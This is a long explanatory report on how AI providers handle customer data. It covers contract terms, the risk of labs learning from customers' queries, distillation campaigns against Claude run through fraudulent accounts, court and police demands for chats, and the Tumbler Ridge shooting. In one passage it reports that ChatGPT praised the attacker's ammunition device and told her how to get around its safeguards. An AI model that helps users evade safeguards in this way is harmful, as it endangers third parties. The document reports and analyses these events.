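Employees may give a lab their firm's knowledge without the firm's consent. The Stack's *OpenAI, Anthropic admissions trigger privacy compliance concerns* reports that Anthropic trains on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless the user opts out, and keeps those chats for five years. The article also quotes a warning that staff often use personal accounts by accident, even when their employer has an enterprise licence. An engineer who pastes source code into a personal account could therefore add it to the next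 model's training data without anyone breaking a contract.

A dominant lab could also make data sharing a condition of access to its best model. Dinneen and Vagle treat this as the main way for a lab to openly get data from customers who don't want to share it. To get the data secretly, a lab would have to break the contract or exploit its gaps.

Labs currently train each new model in a separate run, so a lab that wanted to train on customers' text would have to store it until the next run began. Researchers are working on continual learning, in which a model updates itself from each exchange as it happens. A provider that used this method on customers' queries could learn from them without keeping a log, so zero data retention (ZDR) would no longer prevent the provider from learning from them.

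### What the contracts forbid

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content". The services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025 contains its "develop or improve the Services" promise, and ConductAtlas recorded the same clause in July 2026.

Suppose a start-up sells a legal research tool built on Claude, and Anthropic's product team reads the start-up's prompts to choose features for a rival tool. The training clause doesn't apply, because nobody has trained a model. OpenAI's wording is broader, but OpenAI defines "Services" as its products for businesses and developers, so the wording might not cover an internal research model or a consumer app.

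These gaps are narrower than Dinneen and Vagle suggest, because both contracts contain other limits that they leave out. The sentence before the one they quote from OpenAI's agreement lets the company use content for only four purposes: providing the service, obeying the law, enforcing its policies and preventing abuse. Dinneen and Vagle recommend this kind of list. Anthropic classes customers' content as confidential information, which it may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Reading the start-up's prompts for product ideas would probably breach that clause.

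A larger gap concerns information other than "content", which both companies define as what the customer sends and what the model returns. The labels from OpenAI's classifiers fall outside that definition. If those labels sort requests by subject, OpenAI could see that requests for contract review had doubled in six months without using anything the agreement protects as content. Anthropic says its data on how customers use its products is aggregated and anonymised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. That protects individual customers, but a company can choose which market to enter using totals alone.

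| | Anthropic's standard terms | OpenAI's standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on customers' prompts | Forbidden unless the customer opts in | Forbidden unless the customer agrees |
| Reading prompts for product ideas | Probably a breach of confidentiality | Outside the four permitted purposes |
| Counting uses by subject | Unclear | Probably allowed if it uses only metadata |
| Lost profits after a breach of confidentiality | Excluded | Recoverable |
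| Cap on damages | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

The two contracts differ most in what a customer could recover. If the start-up pays $2 million a year and loses $30 million in profits to a copy of its product, Anthropic's terms rule out a claim for those profits and cap other damages at $2 million. The start-up could still ask for an order to stop the misuse, and a court or arbitrator might refuse to apply the cap to deliberate harm. Under OpenAI's terms, the start-up could claim all $30 million if it proved that the misuse was wilful.

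Dinneen and Vagle warn that a lab may break its contract if it expects to gain more than it would have to pay. If the contract caps damages at $2 million and the lab has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, it would expect to pay at most $200,000.

Both companies can also change their standard terms. Anthropic has to give 30 days' notice, and changes don't apply retroactively. OpenAI exempts orders that both sides have signed, so a bank with a signed order keeps its old terms while a small firm that clicked "I agree" does not. The exemption doesn't cover services launched after the bank signed, which might include new models. OpenAI's wording has already changed once. In its *Business terms* (2023), OpenAI promised not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services, with no exception for customers who agreed to such use. Those terms also did not list preventing abuse among the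 permitted uses.

### Trade secrets and antitrust

A customer could also sue for theft of a trade secret. American law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A firm can lose this protection if it shares the secret with someone who has no duty to keep it confidential, but both companies' contracts impose that duty.

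Identifying the secret would be harder. A drug maker could point to a formula, but the start-up's know-how may consist of thousands of small choices, none secret by itself, spread over millions of words. The law can protect a compilation, but Dinneen and Vagle note that its value must come from being secret, and much of a firm's know-how is valuable because of how the firm applies it.

A customer who sued and won might still not get the secret back. A court can order a company to delete a file, but nobody can reliably remove one customer's knowledge from a trained model. A judge would probably not order the lab to destroy a whole model over one customer's secret, though the lab might have to pay royalties.

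Antitrust law offers customers less protection. Dinneen and Vagle read the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, as covering only the exclusion of rivals. On their reading, it would not stop a dominant lab from exploiting its customers by demanding data in return for access. If the lab later entered a customer's market, courts would normally welcome the added competition, and the customer would have a case only if the lab came dangerously close to monopolising that market. State laws such as California's can reach some conduct before that point but offer weak remedies.

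American law also generally lets a company refuse to supply a competitor, even if the company has a monopoly. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator has proposed a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. Brookings supports the rule but thinks the new legislation it would need is unlikely. The rule would protect the start-up's access to Claude but would not stop Anthropic learning from the start-up's queries.

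### Amazon and its sellers

The closest precedent is Amazon, which runs an online marketplace and also sells its own goods there. European regulators accused it of using sellers' private business data to guide its retail decisions and compete with those sellers. Dinneen and Vagle call this practice replacement through knowledge acquisition "in miniature". Amazon could see from a seller's sales figures, for example, which products were worth stocking, before other retailers could find out.

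The European Commission opened its investigation in July 2019. In December 2022 it accepted Amazon's commitment to stop using the data this way, and closed the case without finding that Amazon had broken the law. The commitment later became a rule in the Digital Markets Act, which doesn't cover AI services. Dinneen and Vagle add that companies often carry out such commitments only in part and that regulators enforce them poorly.

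An AI provider's nearest equivalent to Amazon's sales data is its billing records. If a coding app buys three times as many tokens in June as in March, the provider knows that the app is succeeding, probably before the app's rivals do. It can learn this without reading any prompts, even when the customer has zero data retention (ZDR), because it still needs token counts for billing.

The three and a half years between the start of the investigation and the commitment would be a long time in AI. Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Cursor, a rival tool built largely on Anthropic's models, was one of Anthropic's best customers. By March 2026, according to Brookings, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market and together held more than 70% of it.

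### Entering markets and cutting off rivals

Claude Code's success doesn't show that Anthropic learned from Cursor's prompts. Programmers were already using Copilot and Cursor in large numbers, so anyone could see the demand. Demand for the legal and financial tools that Anthropic released in February 2026 was also easy to see, since lawyers are known to spend much of their time on documents. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell information and software to those professions, fell after the announcement.

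Anthropic also publishes research on how people use its models, as its *Model training notice* explains. Its Economic Index report of September 2025, for example, covered business customers' API traffic and found that coding was the largest use. Publishing this research gives competitors some of the market knowledge, but Anthropic can see the results first and in more detail, perhaps by industry and by week, and it chooses what to publish.

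Anthropic has used its control over access more openly. In 2025, it cut off Windsurf, a start-up whose coding app ran on Claude, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Brookings notes that Anthropic was also promoting Claude Code to the customers Windsurf wanted.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before its launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor while developing its own model.

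If the takeover talks were in the news, Anthropic could have learned about the Windsurf deal without looking at logs. The other two decisions depended on knowing what a rival was doing with Claude. Account activity is a likely source of that knowledge, although Brookings does not say how Anthropic found out. None of the three cases shows that Anthropic copied a customer's product.

The cut-offs show why monitoring for misuse and watching competitors are hard to separate. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", and it can enforce that rule only by finding out what they are building. OpenAI bans the use of its models' output to develop competing models, and its agreement lets it use content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Neither contract contains a matching promise not to compete with the customer.

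### Catching companies that copy the model

Monitoring most clearly serves both safety and profit when it detects distillation, which is training one model on another's replies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

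A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. That looks harmless on its own, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers.

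In September, Anthropic reported much larger campaigns. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals, assuming that the Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns ran for all three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 |
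| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February figure. Some of the traffic came from the labs' own customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded users' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' output.

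Copied models can lack Claude's safeguards. In Anthropic's own research, they gained dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject.

Anthropic learned a lot about its rivals from the investigations, including how Alibaba was building training environments and researching model designs, and how Zhipu filtered and scored its training data. In February Anthropic said it had caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say whether it let the campaign continue to watch it.

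Some of the information belonged to companies that had never chosen to deal with Anthropic. An employee of a Chinese technology company thought they were using DeepSeek to analyse internal documents, but DeepSeek sent the requests to Claude. Anthropic described them as containing the full specifications and strategic aims of the company's flagship AI programme. A competitor would want this kind of information, and Anthropic came across it during a legitimate investigation.

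A provider's next step would help to show its motive. Passing Alibaba's research methods to its own engineers would serve only profit, whereas banning the accounts also serves safety. There is no public evidence that Anthropic passed on such methods. A provider could reduce the temptation by keeping its investigators separate from research and product staff, and letting them share only what those staff need to block an attack.

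Honest customers can also look as if they are copying a model. OpenAI lets businesses train classifiers for their own use on its models' output. A bank that sends a million transactions to build a fraud detector might produce the same repetitive traffic as a rival lab. To clear the bank, OpenAI would have to find out what the bank was building.

### Why a provider might hold back

Some of the labs' customers have acted on suspicion alone. Nvidia, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton demanded new guarantees or cut back their use of the labs' models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*. Both labs replied that by default they don't train on data from enterprise customers. They would presumably lose far more business if a breach were proven, but somebody would have to discover it first.

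Customers also need another provider to switch to. Brookings cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost 90% of the $37 billion enterprise market at the end of 2025. There are only three large suppliers and all of them are moving into applications, so a customer that left one could face the same problem with another.

A firm can keep its queries from AI providers by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Nolan reports that open-weight models accounted for 29% of the traffic through a gateway run by the software company Vercel in July 2026. Vercel's customers are mostly developers, so the share among banks is probably lower. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) found more companies turning to open models for control over their data.

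Prompts may also reveal less than the critics fear, since some of a firm's knowledge is unwritten. A lawyer who repeatedly rejects the model's drafts does reveal some of that knowledge, but if the lawyer edits a draft in a word processor, the provider never sees the changes. Even a provider that copied a customer's product would still lack the rest of the customer's business. Brookings considers the fall in RELX and Thomson Reuters shares an overreaction, since law firms will still want an outside vendor to check software that they rely on.

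Some of this competition would benefit the public. If Anthropic builds a better legal tool than the start-up, lawyers and their clients gain, and Dinneen and Vagle concede that these gains might justify existing firms' losses. The competition is harder to defend if firms respond by keeping their best ideas away from AI, or if the start-up would never have built its tool had it expected its supplier to copy it.

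### What would expose a breach

A customer could test whether a provider trains on its prompts. It would invent 1,000 false facts, such as the name of a supplier that doesn't exist, and write two versions of each. It would toss a coin to decide which version to put in its prompts, and keep the other secret. When the provider released its next model, the customer would ask it which version of each fact was more likely. A model trained on neither version should choose the one from the prompts about 500 times. The chance that it would choose that version 550 times or more by luck is less than one in 1,000.

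A positive result would be strong evidence, as long as no employee had pasted the facts into a personal account. A negative result would prove little, because models often retain no measurable trace of something that appeared only once in their training data, and a provider could train on rewritten prompts that left out the false names.

Regulators can check more directly how providers use customer data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training for the authorities, and Dinneen and Vagle suggest adding outside audits. They would also protect customer companies from antitrust claims for sharing the data terms they have negotiated, since at present the lab knows every customer's terms and each customer knows only its own. Both labs' contracts send most disputes to private arbitration, so one customer's evidence is less likely to reach the others.

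None of this would reveal a product team that used customers' queries to choose its next market. The evidence would be in the company's internal records, such as a product proposal that cites one customer's growth or a log showing that someone with no safety role searched usage data. An auditor with access to those records could find it, and so could a court that ordered the company to produce them. Otherwise, customers would have to rely on an employee to come forward.

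## What do providers disclose to courts and police?

A court can order a provider to produce its customers' chats as well as its internal records, even if the customers have nothing to do with the dispute. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to produce ChatGPT users' chats in a lawsuit about newspaper articles.

### The New York Times orders

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other news organisations brought similar claims. They also wanted to show that ChatGPT repeated their articles to readers. The evidence would be in users' conversations, some of which OpenAI was deleting because it normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it.

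On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep output data it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API traffic. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were exempt. One ChatGPT user asked to join the case and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang refused the request because her order only required a company to keep evidence for a lawsuit. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

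OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September, after the two sides agreed to drop it, but the company had to keep what it had already saved. For 136 days, users could not be sure that OpenAI would erase the chats they deleted.

The news organisations also asked to read 120 million conversations, and accepted OpenAI's offer of a random sample of 20 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, after removing details that identified users. Stein upheld this order too, in January 2026. He reasoned that ChatGPT's users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phones are tapped, because they had sent their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

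The sample is safer than AOL's file of searches because a court order limits who may read it. It is also a random 20 million of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI holds, so it will rarely include enough of one person's conversations to profile them. But it contains whole conversations, and someone who describes a rare disease, a small town and a divorce may be recognisable without a name.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. Such accusations give a provider a reason to keep more data than its privacy policy suggests.

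Most civil cases involving chat records concern one person's chats. For example, a husband may want to know what his wife asked ChatGPT before their divorce. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas issued or approved by California courts and, where the law allows, tells users before it discloses anything. It may object if the husband has not first tried to get the chats from his wife. She will often have them, because ChatGPT keeps conversations until the user deletes them.

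### What police ask for

Governments use different legal tools for different data. A subpoena is a demand for evidence that prosecutors can often issue without a judge's approval. To get a search warrant, they have to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. OpenAI (2026) accepts a subpoena from American authorities for non-content data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details, but requires a warrant or its equivalent for chats. It notifies users before disclosing their data, except when the law forbids this or in exceptional circumstances such as an emergency.

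The table gives the requests OpenAI received in four of the five half-years since January 2024. The early 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. For the earlier periods, the numbers in brackets are the requests that led to disclosure.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 | 37 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) | 71 |
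| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total rose more than twentyfold in two years, but ChatGPT also gained users quickly. It had about 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million by October 2025, a figure that Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, cites. Dividing requests by users gives:

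late 2024: 71 ÷ 200 million ≈ 0.36 per million users

late 2025: 309 ÷ 800 million ≈ 0.39 per million users

Requests, then, grew roughly in line with users until the end of 2025, but faster than users in early 2026. Even if ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by then, the rate would have been 0.79 requests per million users, about double the earlier rate. Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, had predicted a jump. She argued that many more investigators request data once they learn that a company holds useful data and complies with valid orders.

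In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. Police who ask for chats usually have a judge's approval. In an emergency they ask OpenAI to disclose data without it, and the company decides whether the danger is real.

These figures leave out national security orders, which American law lets companies report only in wide bands. OpenAI's band for late 2025 was 0–249. The true number could be zero or large enough to nearly double the 309 requests in the table.

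Anthropic gets far fewer requests. It received one in the second half of 2024, for which it provided no data, and none in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, it received 20 non-content requests and provided data in response to seven. It also received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. Its consumer service is much smaller than ChatGPT, which probably explains most of the difference.

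In another seven requests, investigators asked Anthropic to preserve data while they sought a warrant. In the United States, such a request can preserve an account's data for 90 days, and OpenAI will extend that by another 90. Police who suspect someone can therefore prevent data from being deleted after 30 days, before they have enough evidence to read it.

### Finding the person behind a prompt

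Most warrants name an account, but in 2025 American investigators asked OpenAI who had typed a particular prompt. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. In one prompt, the administrator asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, according to heise online's *Precedent*. The government obtained a warrant for the account's details and other conversations, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

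Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was properly limited. It covered only the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two long, distinctive replies, so it was very unlikely to expose an innocent person. She worries about broader versions, which she calls "reverse prompt warrants". Abdalla (2026) raises the same concern in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a discussion among companies and campaigners, and notes that long conversations may contain especially sensitive information.

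Search engines faced demands for users' queries before AI providers did. In 2005 the US Justice Department, which was defending a law on online pornography, subpoenaed Google for two months of users' searches and every web address in its index. It wanted the data to test how well filters worked. AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft supplied data in response to similar demands, but Google refused. By the time a judge ruled in March 2006, the government had cut its demand to 50,000 addresses and 5,000 searches. The judge ordered Google to hand over the addresses but not the searches, partly because searches can be private even without users' names attached.

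Police later began to ask Google which accounts had searched for a given term. After an arson attack in Denver killed five members of a family in 2020, detectives obtained a warrant for accounts that had searched for the house's address in the previous 15 days. Google found eight, and police used the list to identify three teenagers. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith, but did not settle whether such warrants are lawful. In December 2025 a plurality of Pennsylvania's Supreme Court concluded that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches.

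A warrant for everyone who searched for an address also identifies people who had innocent reasons to look it up, such as a postman or party guests. A warrant for prompts could identify even more people, because a model can search logs by meaning. Police could ask for everyone in a state who had discussed getting abortion pills, without having to guess the exact words they used. OpenAI's policy requires a government request to identify the account "unambiguously", which would give the company grounds to refuse. Pfefferkorn asks whether it would follow that rule when a warrant matched many users.

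Police asked Google which phones had been near crime scenes, and these requests rose from 982 in 2018 to 11,554 in 2020. Google eventually stopped holding Android users' location history on its servers and moved it to their phones. OpenAI can't easily do the same while it offers people their old chats on every device.

### What protects a stored prompt

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine, courts have long held that people lose much of its protection for information they give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. On a strict reading, a prompt sent to OpenAI would have no more protection than bank records do.

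In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court voted five to four to limit the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The majority held that they needed one because the records revealed so much about his life and because a phone creates them without its owner choosing to share anything. Prompts are at least as revealing, but the second reason may not apply, because people choose to type them.

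Email may be the better comparison. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that police need a warrant to read messages stored with an email company, even though the company could open them. A government lawyer could reply that an email company only carries the message, whereas OpenAI is the recipient of the prompt and answers it.

In January 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Chatrie v. United States*, in which police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of the robbery during one hour. Like reverse prompt warrants, the request involved searching many people to find one. But a decision about phone locations would not necessarily settle the law on prompts, because devices record location data automatically, while people write prompts themselves.

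Congress added protection in 1986 with the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars email and cloud companies from disclosing the content of customers' messages to police without a warrant, or to civil litigants even with a subpoena. The Act may not cover chatbots. On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether to keep chats in a court file secret, so other judges could still decide differently after hearing a fuller argument.

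When a company processes data for its customers, the Act protects the content only if the company is not authorized to access it for other purposes. A provider that reserves the right to search chats for misuse, or to train on them, may therefore weaken its customers' legal protection as well as their privacy. If courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, users would depend mainly on the Constitution and on policies such as OpenAI's, which the company can change.

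### Should chats be privileged?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in 2025 that conversations with an AI should have the same kind of legal protection as conversations with a lawyer or a doctor. This protection, called privilege, lets a client refuse to reveal confidential conversations and usually stops the lawyer from revealing them too, even if a court would find them useful. The US Supreme Court extended it to psychotherapists in 1996, reasoning that patients would not speak frankly if a court could later learn what they had said.

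Supporters of a privilege for chatbot conversations can make the same argument. People describe their symptoms, marriages and legal troubles to ChatGPT, and many of them cannot afford a professional. Without that privilege, someone who asks ChatGPT for legal advice may have to disclose the answer, which they could have kept secret if they had paid a lawyer for it.

Critics reply that every privilege keeps evidence from courts, and that existing privileges come with duties. A lawyer can lose their licence for betraying a client, whereas chatbots aren't licensed. People also use the same chatbot for recipes, code and confessions, so a court would need some way to tell which chats deserve protection. The provider might benefit most from a privilege, because the chats that users want to hide are often also the best evidence of how the product behaved, and a company facing a lawsuit could invoke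 its users' privacy to protect itself. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by letting only the user claim the privilege.

Judges have so far applied existing rules to chatbots. Bradley Heppner, a finance executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to develop arguments for his defence and shared the results with his lawyers. The FBI seized the documents. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in New York that prosecutors could read them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to the authorities, so Heppner could not expect them to stay confidential. The same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a plaintiff who had no lawyer to hand over her work with ChatGPT, because he considered the chatbot a tool for preparing a case, much like a word processor.

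Rakoff's ruling concerned a consumer account. A business whose contract forbids the provider from reading or storing its chats would have a stronger claim to confidentiality. The terms providers set for safety reasons may therefore determine whether a court treats a customer's chats as confidential.

### Reports that the law requires

Police also receive information they did not request. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. A company that knowingly fails to report can face a large fine. OpenAI explains that a report to NCMEC may include the material itself and details of the user and the child. Since 2024, companies have had to preserve the contents of their reports for a year.

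OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received. It had made 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory. ChatGPT's growth cannot explain a rise of that size in one year. OpenAI may have improved its detection, and users may have started uploading many more images. The count overstates the number of offenders, because the company can file several reports about one user or one image.

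Matching uploads against known images rarely produces errors, but other reports depend on judgement. Anthropic says that 2,018 of its reports in early 2026 came from software that looks for new images, and that 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or an immediate risk to a child.

Mistakes in detecting child sexual abuse images can be very damaging. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's genital infection because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

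American courts also disagree about what police may do with a report. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that officers needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. Police can usually view an image without a warrant if an employee has already viewed it. This gives providers a legal reason to keep having employees review these images, even for customers who have otherwise ruled out human review.

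### Tumbler Ridge

No general law in the United States requires a chatbot company to report a threat of violence. The Stored Communications Act allows companies to disclose messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also allow this. In 2026, a mass shooting in Canada raised the question of what a company should do when the danger is less certain.

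In June 2025 OpenAI's safety system flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and OpenAI banned it. The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought its owner posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

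Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police.

It is hard to know whether a warning would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the home because of concerns about mental health, and had once taken guns from it, which they later returned to their owner. A report that she was now discussing shootings with a chatbot might have prompted them to visit again, or they might have filed it without acting. OpenAI's failure to notice her second account is easier to criticise, because it had already judged her dangerous enough to ban, and a ban does little to protect anyone if the user can register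 again.

Before the shooting, OpenAI would contact the police if a human reviewer judged that a user posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still requires an imminent and credible risk for a police referral, but reviewers can now find one even if the user has not named a target, method or time. Trained staff review each flag in context, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account to the police under its new criteria.

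Victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the province have sued OpenAI. Thirty of the lawsuits came in one week, and the province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). By November 2026 there were 41 lawsuits.

The plaintiffs rely partly on a California rule that a psychotherapist must protect people a patient threatens. They argue that ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books. OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known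 what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI's position fits poorly with its chief executive's wish for a legal privilege like the one that covers therapy. In California, a therapist's duty to keep secrets ends when a patient becomes a serious danger to others. If legislators gave chatbot companies the privilege, they could reasonably impose the therapist's duty too.

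OpenAI also fought to keep the attacker's chats sealed, citing Canadian privacy law and the police investigation. Corley rejected this in her December ruling, noting that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy and that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. She ordered the release of the chats on 8 December, except those with advice on weapons and explosives. The chats matter to the case because they record ChatGPT's replies as well as the attacker's prompts. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the attacker had made and told her how to get around its safeguards.

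In Canada, Eby called for a national rule on when AI companies must contact the police. Canadian privacy law already lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, so a rule would mainly replace OpenAI's discretion with a duty. Legislators would still have to choose the threshold. If they only repeated "imminent and credible", the company's reviewers would still have to make the hardest judgement.

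### Missed threats and false reports

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It received 146 government requests for content in the entire previous half-year. If it keeps up that pace of referrals, OpenAI will bring more users to the attention of the police by its own decision than in response to warrants.

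OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the number compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including those details.

One case that OpenAI cited shows how hard it is to judge whether a disclosure prevented a crime. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He may have been about to commit murder, but his lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his prompts,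 without ChatGPT's replies.

The complaint matters whether or not he is guilty. "Then I would wait until he was asleep" could come from a real plan or from a thriller that ChatGPT has been helping to write. A provider that refers someone to the police should send enough of the conversation to show which it was, even though that discloses more of what the user said.

Missing a threat can lead to many deaths, which is a reason to report people even on fairly weak evidence. But most people who describe violence to a chatbot will never act on it, and even a careful reviewer will report some of them. Armed officers may then come to their homes, perhaps in a country where the police are violent or where the user's politics are a crime. People with violent thoughts may also stop talking about them to a service that could have steered them towards help. A provider will never hear about most of these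 harms, but it will hear about a missed attack through news coverage and court cases.

Lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge could make that imbalance worse. If courts hold OpenAI liable for threats it failed to report, and users cannot win damages for mistaken reports, its safest policy is to report almost everyone its reviewers worry about. The plaintiffs' argument also depends on OpenAI having flagged and reviewed the account. A rival that never monitored accounts would be harder to sue, so a duty to warn that applied only to companies that monitor them could discourage monitoring.

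Providers have options between doing nothing and calling the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI can notify the parent in cases of acute distress, and in April it planned to let adults name a trusted contact. These measures would suit a user who seems unwell better than one who has bought a gun. In the most doubtful cases, a provider could ask a local crisis team to check on the user without sending a transcript.

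A law could also require companies to record what happened after each referral. If police found a weapon or a plan in 40 of 200 cases, most people would probably accept the intrusion on the other 160. If police found one in only two cases, the case for a higher referral threshold would be much stronger.

### When the provider has no log

Companies cannot disclose records they do not keep. In April 2025 the head of Windscribe, a VPN provider, appeared in a Greek court because a Windscribe user had allegedly committed a crime. Windscribe kept no logs that could identify the user, and the court dismissed the case, according to Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were similarly protected from the preservation order in the New York Times lawsuit because OpenAI had not stored their text.

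ZDR limits what police can obtain less than these cases suggest. Of the 794 requests OpenAI received in early 2026, 620 (78%) were for names, payment details and other non-content data, which a provider still holds under ZDR. Police can also use a warrant to obtain any flagged text that a provider keeps as an exception to ZDR.

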